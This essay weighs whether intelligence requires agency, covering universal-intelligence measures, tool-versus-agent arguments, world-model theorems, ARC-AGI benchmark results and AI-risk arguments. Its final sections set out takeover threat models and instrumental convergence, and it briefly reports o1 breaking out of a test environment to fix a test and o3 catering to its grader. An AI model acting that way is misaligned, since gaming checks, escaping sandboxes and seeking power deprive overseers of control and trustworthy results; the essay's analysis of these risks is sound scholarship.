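Cockshott and Michaelson concede that interaction gives a computer access to more information. They describe a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, about half a million. However long the computer runs without input, the contents of its disk and its output can contain barely more information than the chip did, because the chip's program determines them. A keyboard or network connection can bring in far more.

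One could treat agency in the same way, as equipment attached to an intelligent system. A language-model agent fits this description closely, because a surrounding program supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. But computer scientists had good reason to keep the narrower concept of computation. Turing, Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had each defined computability differently, and the three definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Definitions of intelligence haven't converged like this. A base model would probably rank above the chatbot made from it under some definitions and below it under others.

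### When the reference machine changes the score

Computation also doesn't depend on the choice of hardware, because one universal computer can imitate another using a translating program of fixed length. If a 300-bit program lets machine A run anything written for machine B, the shortest description of anything is at most 300 bits longer on A than on B. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine therefore has a limited effect on prediction. When a program generates a sequence of digits, Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, and switching the reference machine changes that limit only by a constant.

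Universal intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards with more weight on simpler environments, has no such protection. Leike and Hutter show this by choosing reference machines on which certain threats have very short descriptions. For example, an environment might behave normally as long as the agent does nothing, but give no further reward once the agent does anything else. Suppose AIXI, the theoretical agent ranked highest by Legg and Hutter's measure, expects a reward of 0.1 from doing nothing, and the choice of reference machine makes it 99% confident that the threat is real. Any other action can then be worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI does nothing. Doing nothing produces no evidence against the threat, so AIXI never discovers that the threat is false.

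A predictor can't get stuck in this way, because it sees the next digit whatever it guesses. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and bad assumptions can keep it from taking the actions that would correct them. *Bad Universal Priors* gives another example, in which AIXI earns a reward for each correct digit but expects a penalty for abandoning a policy that gets only one in three right, so it does worse than someone tossing a coin. If it maximized only the next reward, the expected penalty wouldn't affect its choices and it would predict well.

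The choice of machine can change a score by almost any amount. On a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores very close to the maximum. On another, the AIXI built for the original machine scores close to 0 while some other policies score close to 1. *Bad Universal Priors* also describes a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none. No agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999 on that machine, and its score depends almost entirely on whether its first action happens to be the right one.

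Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. This doesn't reliably exclude rigged machines. If a machine is rigged so that the agent abandons its policy only when it expects a reward below 1/1,024, ten bits are enough for that machine to imitate the ordinary one. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. In 2007, Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could reorder agents, but hoped the effect would be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The later results come from rigged machines, so they don't refute that hope.

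*Bad Universal Priors* therefore weakens the comparison between computation and agent-based intelligence. It partly supports the comparison for prediction, which can largely be defined regardless of the machine used, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also observes. This favours definitions without agency. But a constant can be large enough to matter in a short test, and agents' scores are unstable because of a real difficulty, which is that acting on mistaken assumptions can prevent a system from learning that they are mistaken. A definition based on prediction is more stable partly because it leaves this problem out.

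Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues more broadly that what a program does depends on its interpreter, the hardware or software that turns its code into action. He writes the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the system pursues its goals. He concludes that any claim about how well f₁ performs by itself is subjective. He calls the idea of an intelligent program computational dualism, and compares it to Descartes's theory that a non-physical mind controls the body through the pineal gland.

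He is right that a program has no performance without something to run it. But "subjective" seems too strong, because once testers specify the interpreter, they can all check the same result. Computation also depends on interpreters, and the concept remains usable because machines can simulate one another. Here, the score changes with the interpreter, as it does when a tester clears a chatbot's conversation after every round.

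Bennett's alternative treats a mind as part of its environment but doesn't require the system to want anything. He describes tasks by their inputs and outputs, and says that "goal directed" just means that some outputs are correct and others are not. He equates intelligence with generalizing efficiently from examples to new cases. An examiner could supply the standard of correctness, so a theory can require hardware and a body without requiring the system to have its own goals.

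### Intelligence as coping with limits

Some researchers would reject the comparison because they think intelligence, unlike computation, is the ability to cope with limits. Legg and Hutter quote several definitions of this kind. Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. On Wang's view, AIXI is a poor model of intelligence because it has unlimited computing power.

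Chess shows why Wang's view is attractive. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, according to New Savanna's *Three Principles of Intelligence (That Aren't Principles of Computation)* (2026), a blog post that Claude 4.5 drafted after long conversations with the blog's author. With unlimited time, a short program could examine them all and play perfectly without judging which moves deserve attention. People can't examine them all, so they need that judgement, and it is much of what we admire in strong players.

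The post calls finite resources and a physical setting "constitutive" of intelligence and says they determine how intelligence has to work. A mathematical proof is valid whether it takes a second or a century, but a deer's visual system can't use more energy than the deer can get from its food. This limit explains why deer need quick, approximate vision, but it doesn't show that scarcity is part of the definition of seeing well, since a deer in a zoo sees no worse when somebody else finds its food. Similarly, a chess player who gets an extra hour to think doesn't become less intelligent.

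Still, Legg and Hutter dismiss resource limits too quickly. A limit can exclude Block's lookup table, so including one isn't necessarily superfluous or wrong. If limits belong in the definition, the comparison with computation loses one of its premises, but agency would still need a separate argument. The bracket checker works within limited memory by deleting matched pairs, and it doesn't need goals of its own to do so. Wang's definition mentions an agent, but his emphasis on scarce resources doesn't explain why the system has to be one.

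Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have extended his idea of universality from computation to intelligence. A universal machine can run any other machine's program, but usually much more slowly. If intelligence means behaving in ways that suit the circumstances, speed presumably matters, and the universal machine may be much less intelligent than the one it imitates. Easwaran adds that one might also think the intelligence lies in the code for the imitated machine.

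Turing's wording supports the point about speed. He said that one digital computer could do the work of all the others "considerations of speed apart", and he required it to have enough memory and a suitable program before it could play the imitation game. A car that works out when to brake only after it has crashed has computed the correct answer, but nobody would call its driving intelligent. A tester can account for this by including a deadline in the task, which still doesn't require the system to have goals of its own. Easwaran's point about code is harder to answer. A new laptop with no software can run any program that fits, yet it isn't intelligent, so being general in Turing's sense brings a machine very little closer to general intelligence.

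### Babbage's engine and the oracle

The comparison with computation shows that a feature can accompany every known example of something without being part of the concept. So the fact that people and animals have both intelligence and agency isn't enough to show that intelligence requires agency. But the comparison can't show that agency merely accompanies intelligence, as electricity accompanies computation. Some features that accompany every example are part of the concept, as steering is part of driving a bus.

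Babbage never finished his Analytical Engine, but Turing and anyone else who understood the design could agree that the finished machine would compute. Language models already exist, and the best of them answer hard questions very well, but people who agree about what the models can do still disagree about whether that is intelligence.

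## Whether intelligence depends on agency in practice

Even if a definition of intelligence leaves agency out, agency may still be necessary for building anything intelligent. Three separate claims link the two. The claim about meaning is that calling something intelligent implies it is an agent. The claim about learning is that a system has to act to become intelligent. The claim about performance is that a system that can act gets better results than one that can't.

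The claims about learning and performance can be true even if the claim about meaning is false. A doctor learned medicine partly by treating patients, and she diagnoses more accurately when she can order a blood test. But if a colleague describes a case over the phone, she may name the disease without examining or treating anyone, and her answer is no less intelligent.

People arguing about AI often mean different things when they call intelligence and agency "independent". The computer scientist Boaz Barak used the word in the comments on his 2023 post *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, which likens a language model to a forklift that supplies strength while its driver supplies goals. A commenter, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that the two are logically independent, because it is possible to have much of one and little of the other, but that they are correlated.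 Another commenter doubted the correlation because ants outnumber all cleverer creatures and their colonies go to war and keep livestock. The correlation depends on what one counts, and evidence about ants doesn't establish what engineers can build.

### Choosing what to learn from

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues for both the learning and the performance claims in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who expected advanced AI to be a tool like Google Maps. Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both first calculate which action would best serve some objective, given existing data. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. On this description, tools and agents are equally intelligent, because all the thinking happens in the step they share.

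Gwern objects that an agent can improve that step by choosing its data. Suppose a chemist knows only that a compound breaks down somewhere between 0 and 100°C, and wants to find the temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree. If she picks each test temperature after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. If she must rely on old records of tests at random temperatures, she will need about a thousand of them for similar precision. Gwern cites the general result that, for some problems, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

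Another weakness of old records is that many come from experts, who avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on their records never learns what those mistakes lead to. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It became about as good as a professional by learning to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Gwern also gives a proof, described as trivial, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern admits that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two equally intelligent. The proof also ignores that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. Gwern concedes both points, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn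 anything complex from scratch".

The argument also depends on what counts as an action. Gwern's list ranges from experiments in the outside world to attention, which gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others. Nearly every current language model uses attention, so by this standard even a base model is constantly acting. People who doubt that a chatbot is an agent already know that it uses attention, so this sense of "action" won't change their minds. The chemist and AlphaGo are better examples, because their choices affect what they see next.

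These examples support the claim about learning, but the finished system doesn't have to be an agent. AlphaGo learned by playing, yet one of its trained networks only estimates who is winning in a given position, and does so well. The learner also doesn't have to be the one who acts. If the chemist publishes her ten results, other people can learn from them without running a test, and language models have learned chemistry from people who ran the experiments. But a system that only reads can't choose the next experiment, so it depends on others when nobody has yet collected the evidence it needs.

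### Animals, and training that produces both

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, find the same connection in natural history. Their working paper (updated July 2026) describes agency as seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A system can have more or less of each. A sponge larva can't plan and has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef.

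Chai and Railton argue that early organisms had to solve problems of survival by acting, and could learn when the results differed from what they expected. Later organisms with more of these capacities could solve a wider range of problems, so intelligence and agency evolved together. They see a similar pattern in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which got better as its developers removed human input and let it learn from its own games.

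This history is plausible, but evolution could hardly have produced intelligence without agency. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and a creature that understood its surroundings perfectly but never acted would leave none. The absence of oracles in nature is therefore little evidence that engineers can't build one. Learning from feedback doesn't require action either, since a base model learns from its errors in predicting text that it can't affect. Chai and Railton themselves mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system that people don't usually consider an agent.

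Kokotajlo replied to Barak that, in practice, the main methods of producing either intelligence or agency produce both. For example, training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks makes it highly agentic and also gives it a good representation of the world. He granted that training a model to predict text mostly produces intelligence without agency. But he thought that unlimited training of this kind would eventually produce agency too, and that companies would be under pressure to turn predictors into agents anyway.

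He was right about the pressure toward agents, since much language model use had moved to them by late 2026. But his concession about prediction provides most of the support Barak needs. If training on text mostly produces intelligence without agency, developers can separate the two at least to the extent that base models are intelligent.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that agency tends to come with greater ability, so AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The experiments with o3 fit this view, because the model catered more to its grader as reinforcement learning went on. But reinforcement learning rewards results, so the experiments don't show that a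 model trained only to predict would become driven as it improved.

### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out a world model from its choices. A world model here is an estimate, for every state of the environment and every action, of how likely each possible next state is.

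The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can always see the current state in full, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, for example, the agent's chance must be at least 80% of the best possible.

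The proof gives the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The robot can press a red button and succeed if the door opens on *at most* k of the next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and succeed if it opens on *more than* k. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the more likely result. When k is 29, the blue bet wins about 54% of the time. When k is 30, the red bet wins about 55% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches from blue to red when k reaches 30, which reveals the 30% even if nobody can find that number inside the robot.

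If the true probability is P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the door example, a perfect agent's choices on goals of depth 101 let us estimate the 30% figure to within about 6.5 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the margin is about 9.2 points. At depth 10,001, both margins are a tenth as large.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that considers only the next step. If a robot needs the door open at the next step, and pushing is its best option, it should push whether that works 30% or 60% of the time, so we can't tell from its choice how likely pushing is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not have learned a world model.

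*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose at random, although random choices make the estimates less accurate. Its version of the theorem also requires competence at far fewer goals. In Richens and colleagues' simulations, which had 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated the competence assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

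The theorem implies that a capable enough agent must contain a world model, but not that every system containing a world model is an agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, which can predict what happens next without trying to bring anything about. Richens and colleagues point out that a system may have a good world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. They also describe passive oracles as "essentially world models".

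This gives little support to the view that intelligence depends on agency. The theorem shows that agents need knowledge, and someone can accept that while holding that knowledge doesn't require agency. But it doesn't show that the two are easy to separate, because having information is different from being able to use it. The rules of chess are a complete world model of the board, since they determine which position follows each legal move, but knowing them isn't enough to play well. A good player also has to plan, by working out which moves lead to a win. An oracle that could report only the result of each single move would leave the planning to its user. One that could answer "What should White play?" would have done the planning, even if it had no preference about who won.

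### Whether a more useful system is more intelligent

Barak agrees with Gwern that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't argue that humans must always be involved. But he distinguishes usefulness from intelligence, and denies that agents will be more intelligent than tools.

Barak's reason is the amount of computation that training takes. A large language model goes through an enormous number of small adjustments, and he thinks it would be impossible to make that many by having the model act and wait for a reward each time. Existing text provides examples much faster. In 2023 he estimated that next-token prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation that went into a system like ChatGPT, and he concluded that most of the system's intelligence came from the predictor.

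The conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage. A surgeon's general education takes far longer than her training in a particular operation, but she couldn't perform the operation without that training. The figure also describes the models of 2023, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Barak accepted that self-play improved Go programs beyond the level of the human games they had learned from, and thought a language model might improve similarly by writing scientific papers and reviewing them. He saw no reason why the resulting model would need goals.

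Results on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of puzzles, suggest that the later stages matter for more than usefulness. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The task is passive, so a system that can't act has no obvious disadvantage. Yet base models still did poorly on it in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models made real progress only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through problems at length before answering. These models differed from base models in both their training and the number of steps they took, so the comparison shows that prediction training alone was not enough, but not which difference was responsible.

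The philosopher Luciano Floridi also separates intelligence from agency. But while Barak thinks language models have intelligence without agency, Floridi calls them "intelligence-free agents", which can act successfully without understanding anything. They disagree partly because they use the words differently. Barak counts solving problems as intelligence, whereas Floridi associates intelligence with understanding and reflection. In an earlier paper, Floridi and Sanders defined an agent as something that initiates a change in its surroundings, and accepted that an earthquake would qualify.

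Maud van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that such a broad concept explains very little, since one could simply call both a person and an earthquake causes. She also denies that language models act without intelligence. A user has to write a suitable prompt and check the result, so a person and a model produce the text together, and the person contributes intelligence.

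Her objection to the definition is sound. The argument about partnership fits the chatbots of 2023 better than a programming agent that works for hours from one instruction. It also shows only that the person in the partnership is intelligent, not whether the model is too. A pupil may contribute intelligence to a lesson even when the teacher sets the question and marks the answer.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, doubt that AI research needs the concept of an agent. They argue that describing a language model's "beliefs" and "planning" adds nothing to a mathematical description of its calculations, and may mislead people about how the model works. They suggest looking for intelligence in world models, physical materials and the behaviour of whole systems. Their main evidence is an analysis of the research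 literature, which can show that researchers dispute the concept but not that systems designed without it would perform as well.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests abilities that static puzzles leave out. A system plays unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what its actions do and how to win, and it has to plan its moves. The score compares how many actions the system and people take, which penalises blind trial and error.

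People could solve every game at the launch, while the leading models scored below 1%. Those models were already good at many static reasoning tasks, but the result does not establish that they had intelligence and lacked agency, because models have also scored near zero on new static puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0% on its harder successor, which is also static. Training on similar puzzles may also have raised scores on the older ones. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had never mentioned it, and took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included such puzzles.

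Scores on the games rose within months. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize publishes results on both the static and the interactive tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (static) | ARC-AGI-3 (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
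| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Inkling 2 Small solves four out of five static puzzles but makes almost no progress in the games. This fits the prediction in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that interactive tests would require new abilities, such as exploration, planning and memory. None of these models is good at the games and bad at the puzzles, so playing well may require most of the abilities the puzzles test as well as others. The highest interactive scores appear to come from adapted setups, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% on the standard setup are still far above the scores in the lower half of the table.

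However, the games don't require a system to have goals of its own. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test, and says a player must choose its targets using "its own intrinsic drive" and clues from the game. But the designers have already decided what counts as winning, so the player has to discover a goal they assigned but didn't state, as an agent does in Legg and Hutter's environments. Training could make a system good at finding out what a game rewards without making it want anything outside the game.

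### One answer or many steps

The program around a model can greatly change its score. The first row of the next table comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning kept and older material summarised. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup carried forward only the notes the model selected, while the adapted one also preserved its earlier reasoning.

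| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Each row compares the same model with itself, so the difference comes from the surrounding program. This supports a limited form of the claim about performance, since remembering one's reasoning helps in a long task. A chess player who forgot her plan after every move would also do badly, and we would blame her memory before concluding that she was unintelligent. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in its own compact shorthand and used them to track the game and plan its moves, as the world-model theorem might lead one to expect.

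These runs all involve taking many steps, in one of two ways, so they don't compare taking many steps with giving a single answer. A more direct experiment would give the same model the same questions twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing tools and as many steps as it needed. It would also have to equalise computation, because taking more steps usually uses more of it. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide this comparison, because nobody can discover how an unfamiliar game works without making a move.

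Song and colleagues' experiment with the Game of 24 comes closer. GPT-4.1 did much better when it could see its earlier attempts and their rewards than when the researchers drew many separate answers and kept the best. A model can therefore gain from building on earlier attempts, beyond what it gains from having many chances. But the experiment used one kind of arithmetic puzzle, and the model rated its own work, so the result is weak evidence about how much a system gains from getting new information from the world.

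Getting better results by working over many steps doesn't show that agency is part of intelligence. A doctor diagnoses more accurately with a blood test, but the test doesn't make her more intelligent. A model that uses a calculator to avoid arithmetic mistakes may likewise improve its results without becoming more intelligent. If it detects that an approach has failed and finds a better one, it is more natural to call the improvement intelligence, whether or not the model has any goal beyond answering the question.

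### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics seems a good place to look for intelligence without agency. Someone states a problem, a system returns a proof, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on the system's goals. If a base model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in a single response, that would be very strong evidence that a system can be intelligent without being an agent.

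However, a finished proof doesn't show how it was found. Developers may have trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model may have made thousands of attempts, kept notes on what failed, and used a proof checker to find wrong steps. People may also have suggested the approach or chosen which attempts to pursue. In any of these cases, only the finished proof would resemble an oracle's answer, not the process of finding it.

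Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge produced the Riemann proof while working with Claude, which leaves open how they divided the work and how many steps Claude took. ARC Prize links this proof, and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, to the abilities that its games test: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. ARC Prize may be inclined to see these abilities elsewhere because it designed a test of them. But its description is plausible, since mathematicians usually find long proofs by trying ideas that fail and learning from the failures.

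If the models did work this way, the proofs are poor evidence for non-agentic intelligence. They may support the claim about performance, but only if the same models would have failed to find them in a single response. They don't support the claim about meaning, because a system can search for a proof over thousands of steps while pursuing a goal a mathematician gave it.

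## What the choice of definition changes in arguments about AI risk

Many researchers worry that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more intelligent than any person, could take control away from people. The usual argument is that such a system would achieve its goals, so if its goals conflicted with ours, we would lose. Whether this argument needs evidence that the system has goals depends on what "intelligent" means. With a goal-based definition, the argument runs:

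1. A superintelligent system is far better than people at achieving its goals.
2. Its goals conflict with ours.
3. So it will usually achieve its goals at the expense of ours.

Line 1 is true by definition. If "intelligent" instead means good at predicting and reasoning, the argument needs two more lines:

1. A superintelligent system is far better than people at predicting and reasoning.
2. It uses these abilities to pursue goals.
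3. A system that does so is far better than people at achieving its goals.
4. Its goals conflict with ours.
5. So it will usually achieve its goals at the expense of ours.

Line 1 is again true by definition, but lines 2 and 3 are claims about the world. Line 2 is false of an oracle that only answers questions. Line 3 could be false if people kept control of the money, machines and permissions that the system needed.

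The goal-based definition shortens the argument for AI risk but doesn't strengthen it, because a definition can't affect what engineers will build. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they will build a system with vastly superhuman reasoning, and a 50% chance that such a system would pursue goals. Under the ability-based definition, the chance of superintelligence is 60%, and the chance of a superintelligence with goals is half that, or 30%. Under the goal-based definition, the chance of superintelligence is itself 30%, because only systems with goals count. The mistake is to take the 60% from evidence about reasoning, such as exam scores, and then treat the existence of goals as settled by definition.

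A high score on Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't show what, if anything, a system would pursue when nobody was sending it rewards.

### Measuring what matters for control

Everitt, Lea and Hutter defend Legg and Hutter's definition in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), arguing that it "measures what matters for control". An agent that is more intelligent in this sense has more control over the parts of its environment that affect its goals. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, that agent will typically succeed and the other will fail.

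Researchers studying AI risk have good reason to define intelligence by goal achievement. Carnap held that a replacement for a vague concept should suit the purpose it will be used for, and someone who wants to know which of two rivals will win should measure how well each achieves its goals.

However, the formal score only roughly predicts which agent would win a contest. Legg and Hutter's simple learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess but outscores it, because most of the score comes from very simple environments. Anyone worried that an AI could outmanoeuvre a government needs to know how it performs in politics, business and computer security, not its average over all computable environments. Resources also matter, since a guard may have more control than a much smarter prisoner.

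The review also reports a view from Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, that fits the definition less well. He argues that AI tools could do more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, although no part of it was an agent. This might avoid some of the dangers of systems that make long-term plans. But Everitt, Lea and Hutter note that a collection of specialised tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if none of the tools had them.

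### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The claim that a superintelligent system's goals might conflict with ours usually rests on the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

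The orthogonality thesis is close to a truism under a goal-based definition. If intelligence is success at achieving goals, whatever they are, then having a pointless or cruel goal doesn't make an agent less intelligent. Under an ability-based definition, the thesis is the more substantial claim that knowing more and reasoning better would not by themselves give an agent decent aims.

Bostrom describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which sounds like a list of abilities. But his orthogonality thesis covers only agents, and a system without goals has no position on the goal axis. One could extend the thesis to say that any level of intelligence can also exist without goals, which would make line 2 of the longer argument harder to take for granted.

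The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that conflict is likely. To argue that it is, Bostrom relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An agent could better count sand, cure diseases or do almost anything else if it stayed in existence, kept its goals unchanged and acquired resources. These reasons apply only to a system that has final goals, and mainly to one whose goals extend some way into the future.

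Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. People imagine a system with all our mental abilities, only greater, when they argue that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, but they mean only skill at finding means to a given end when they argue that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon think that a system with all our abilities could reflect on its goals and revise them on ethical grounds, as people sometimes do. A system with only the narrower skill might resemble AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but has no model of the world beyond the board.

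The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that skill at achieving goals is enough for the whole argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It can reflect on the switch but must judge it by its current goal, and protecting ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips. It would agree to switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips if it refused and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed.

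His example shows that an AI could be very good at reflection and still keep a terrible goal. But he also says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that serves no goal, and concludes that it makes sense to treat all intelligence as goal-serving. An ability can serve a goal that its possessor doesn't have, as a calculator's arithmetic serves its user's goals. Both papers are about whether an agent that already has goals would change them, so neither shows that a superintelligent system would have goals.

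### Agency as a matter of degree

Richard Ngo treats goal-directed agency as a property separate from intelligence. He breaks it down into six traits, each a matter of degree:

| Trait | What a system with the trait does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out of its picture of the world |
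| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A program that reacts only to its latest input |
| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | A program that follows fixed rules whatever happens |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | An assistant concerned only with this afternoon's task |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A system whose parts pull in different directions |
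| Flexibility | Changes its plans when circumstances change | A robot that repeats a movement after someone removes the object |

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system that sends drivers around traffic jams is slightly consequentialist. An oracle could answer questions while lacking either planning or consequentialism.

This approach replaces the missing premise about goals with several more specific ones. For example, a language-model agent that books trains may plan ten steps ahead and be flexible enough to get around a broken website. But if its goal ends when the ticket arrives, it has little reason to seek power. The content of the goal also matters. Ngo points out that even a highly agentic AI might never seek influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

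Ngo argues that training has to develop agency, which doesn't simply emerge from high intelligence. A language model might acquire none of the six traits and still learn to answer questions that no human can, much as our visual system does sophisticated processing without having goals of its own. But Ngo also gives reasons to expect AI systems to become agents. Systems trained in an open-ended environment would do better if they planned far ahead, and he expects, as Kokotajlo does, commercial pressure to build agents.

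Ngo thinks an AI's goals could grow beyond the scale of its training tasks, much as human goals have grown. Humans evolved in circumstances that gave them no reason to care about events centuries away, but some now devote their lives to influencing them. Ngo also mentions that people might hand power to AI systems that never sought it, a danger that doesn't involve goals and that neither version of the risk argument covers.

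### Steering a forklift

Boaz Barak uses his comparison between a language model and a forklift to argue about which part of an AI system could be dangerous. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, he observes that he is much weaker than a champion strongwoman but could lift more than she can if he drove a forklift. It therefore makes sense to think of strength as belonging to a whole system, and he suggests thinking of intelligence in the same way. His argument about safety runs:

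1. Training on text supplies nearly all of a language model's intelligence.
2. This training produces a model without goals.
3. A comparatively small addition, such as fine-tuning or a prompt, supplies the goals.
4. So the part that we need to align, by making its goals match ours, is not the part that supplies the intelligence.

If Barak is right, researchers could focus on something much smaller than the full model. Power might also be more widely spread, because many agents could use the same model and a malicious agent would not automatically be more intelligent than the others. Barak therefore expects many competing agents rather than one dominant agent, though he says this might not be safer. His expectation depends on the other agents having access to an equally good model.

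One objection is that the model and whatever steers it act as a single agent. Suppose a small program with a fraudulent goal queries a language model for the next step, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats the process. The pair pursues the fraud with all the model's intelligence, and it makes no difference to the victims which part supplied the goal. Both extra lines of the ability-based argument may be true of the pair even if line 2 is false of the model alone.

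Barak can accept this, because he already treats intelligence as belonging to the whole system. His claim is about where to intervene, and replacing a forklift's driver changes where the load goes. But the parts of an AI system may be harder to separate than a forklift and its driver. Fine-tuning usually changes the same parameters that store the model's knowledge, so a fine-tuned chatbot may contain no separate driver to inspect. And if training for results contributes much to a model's capability, as the progress of reasoning models suggests, line 1 is doubtful too.

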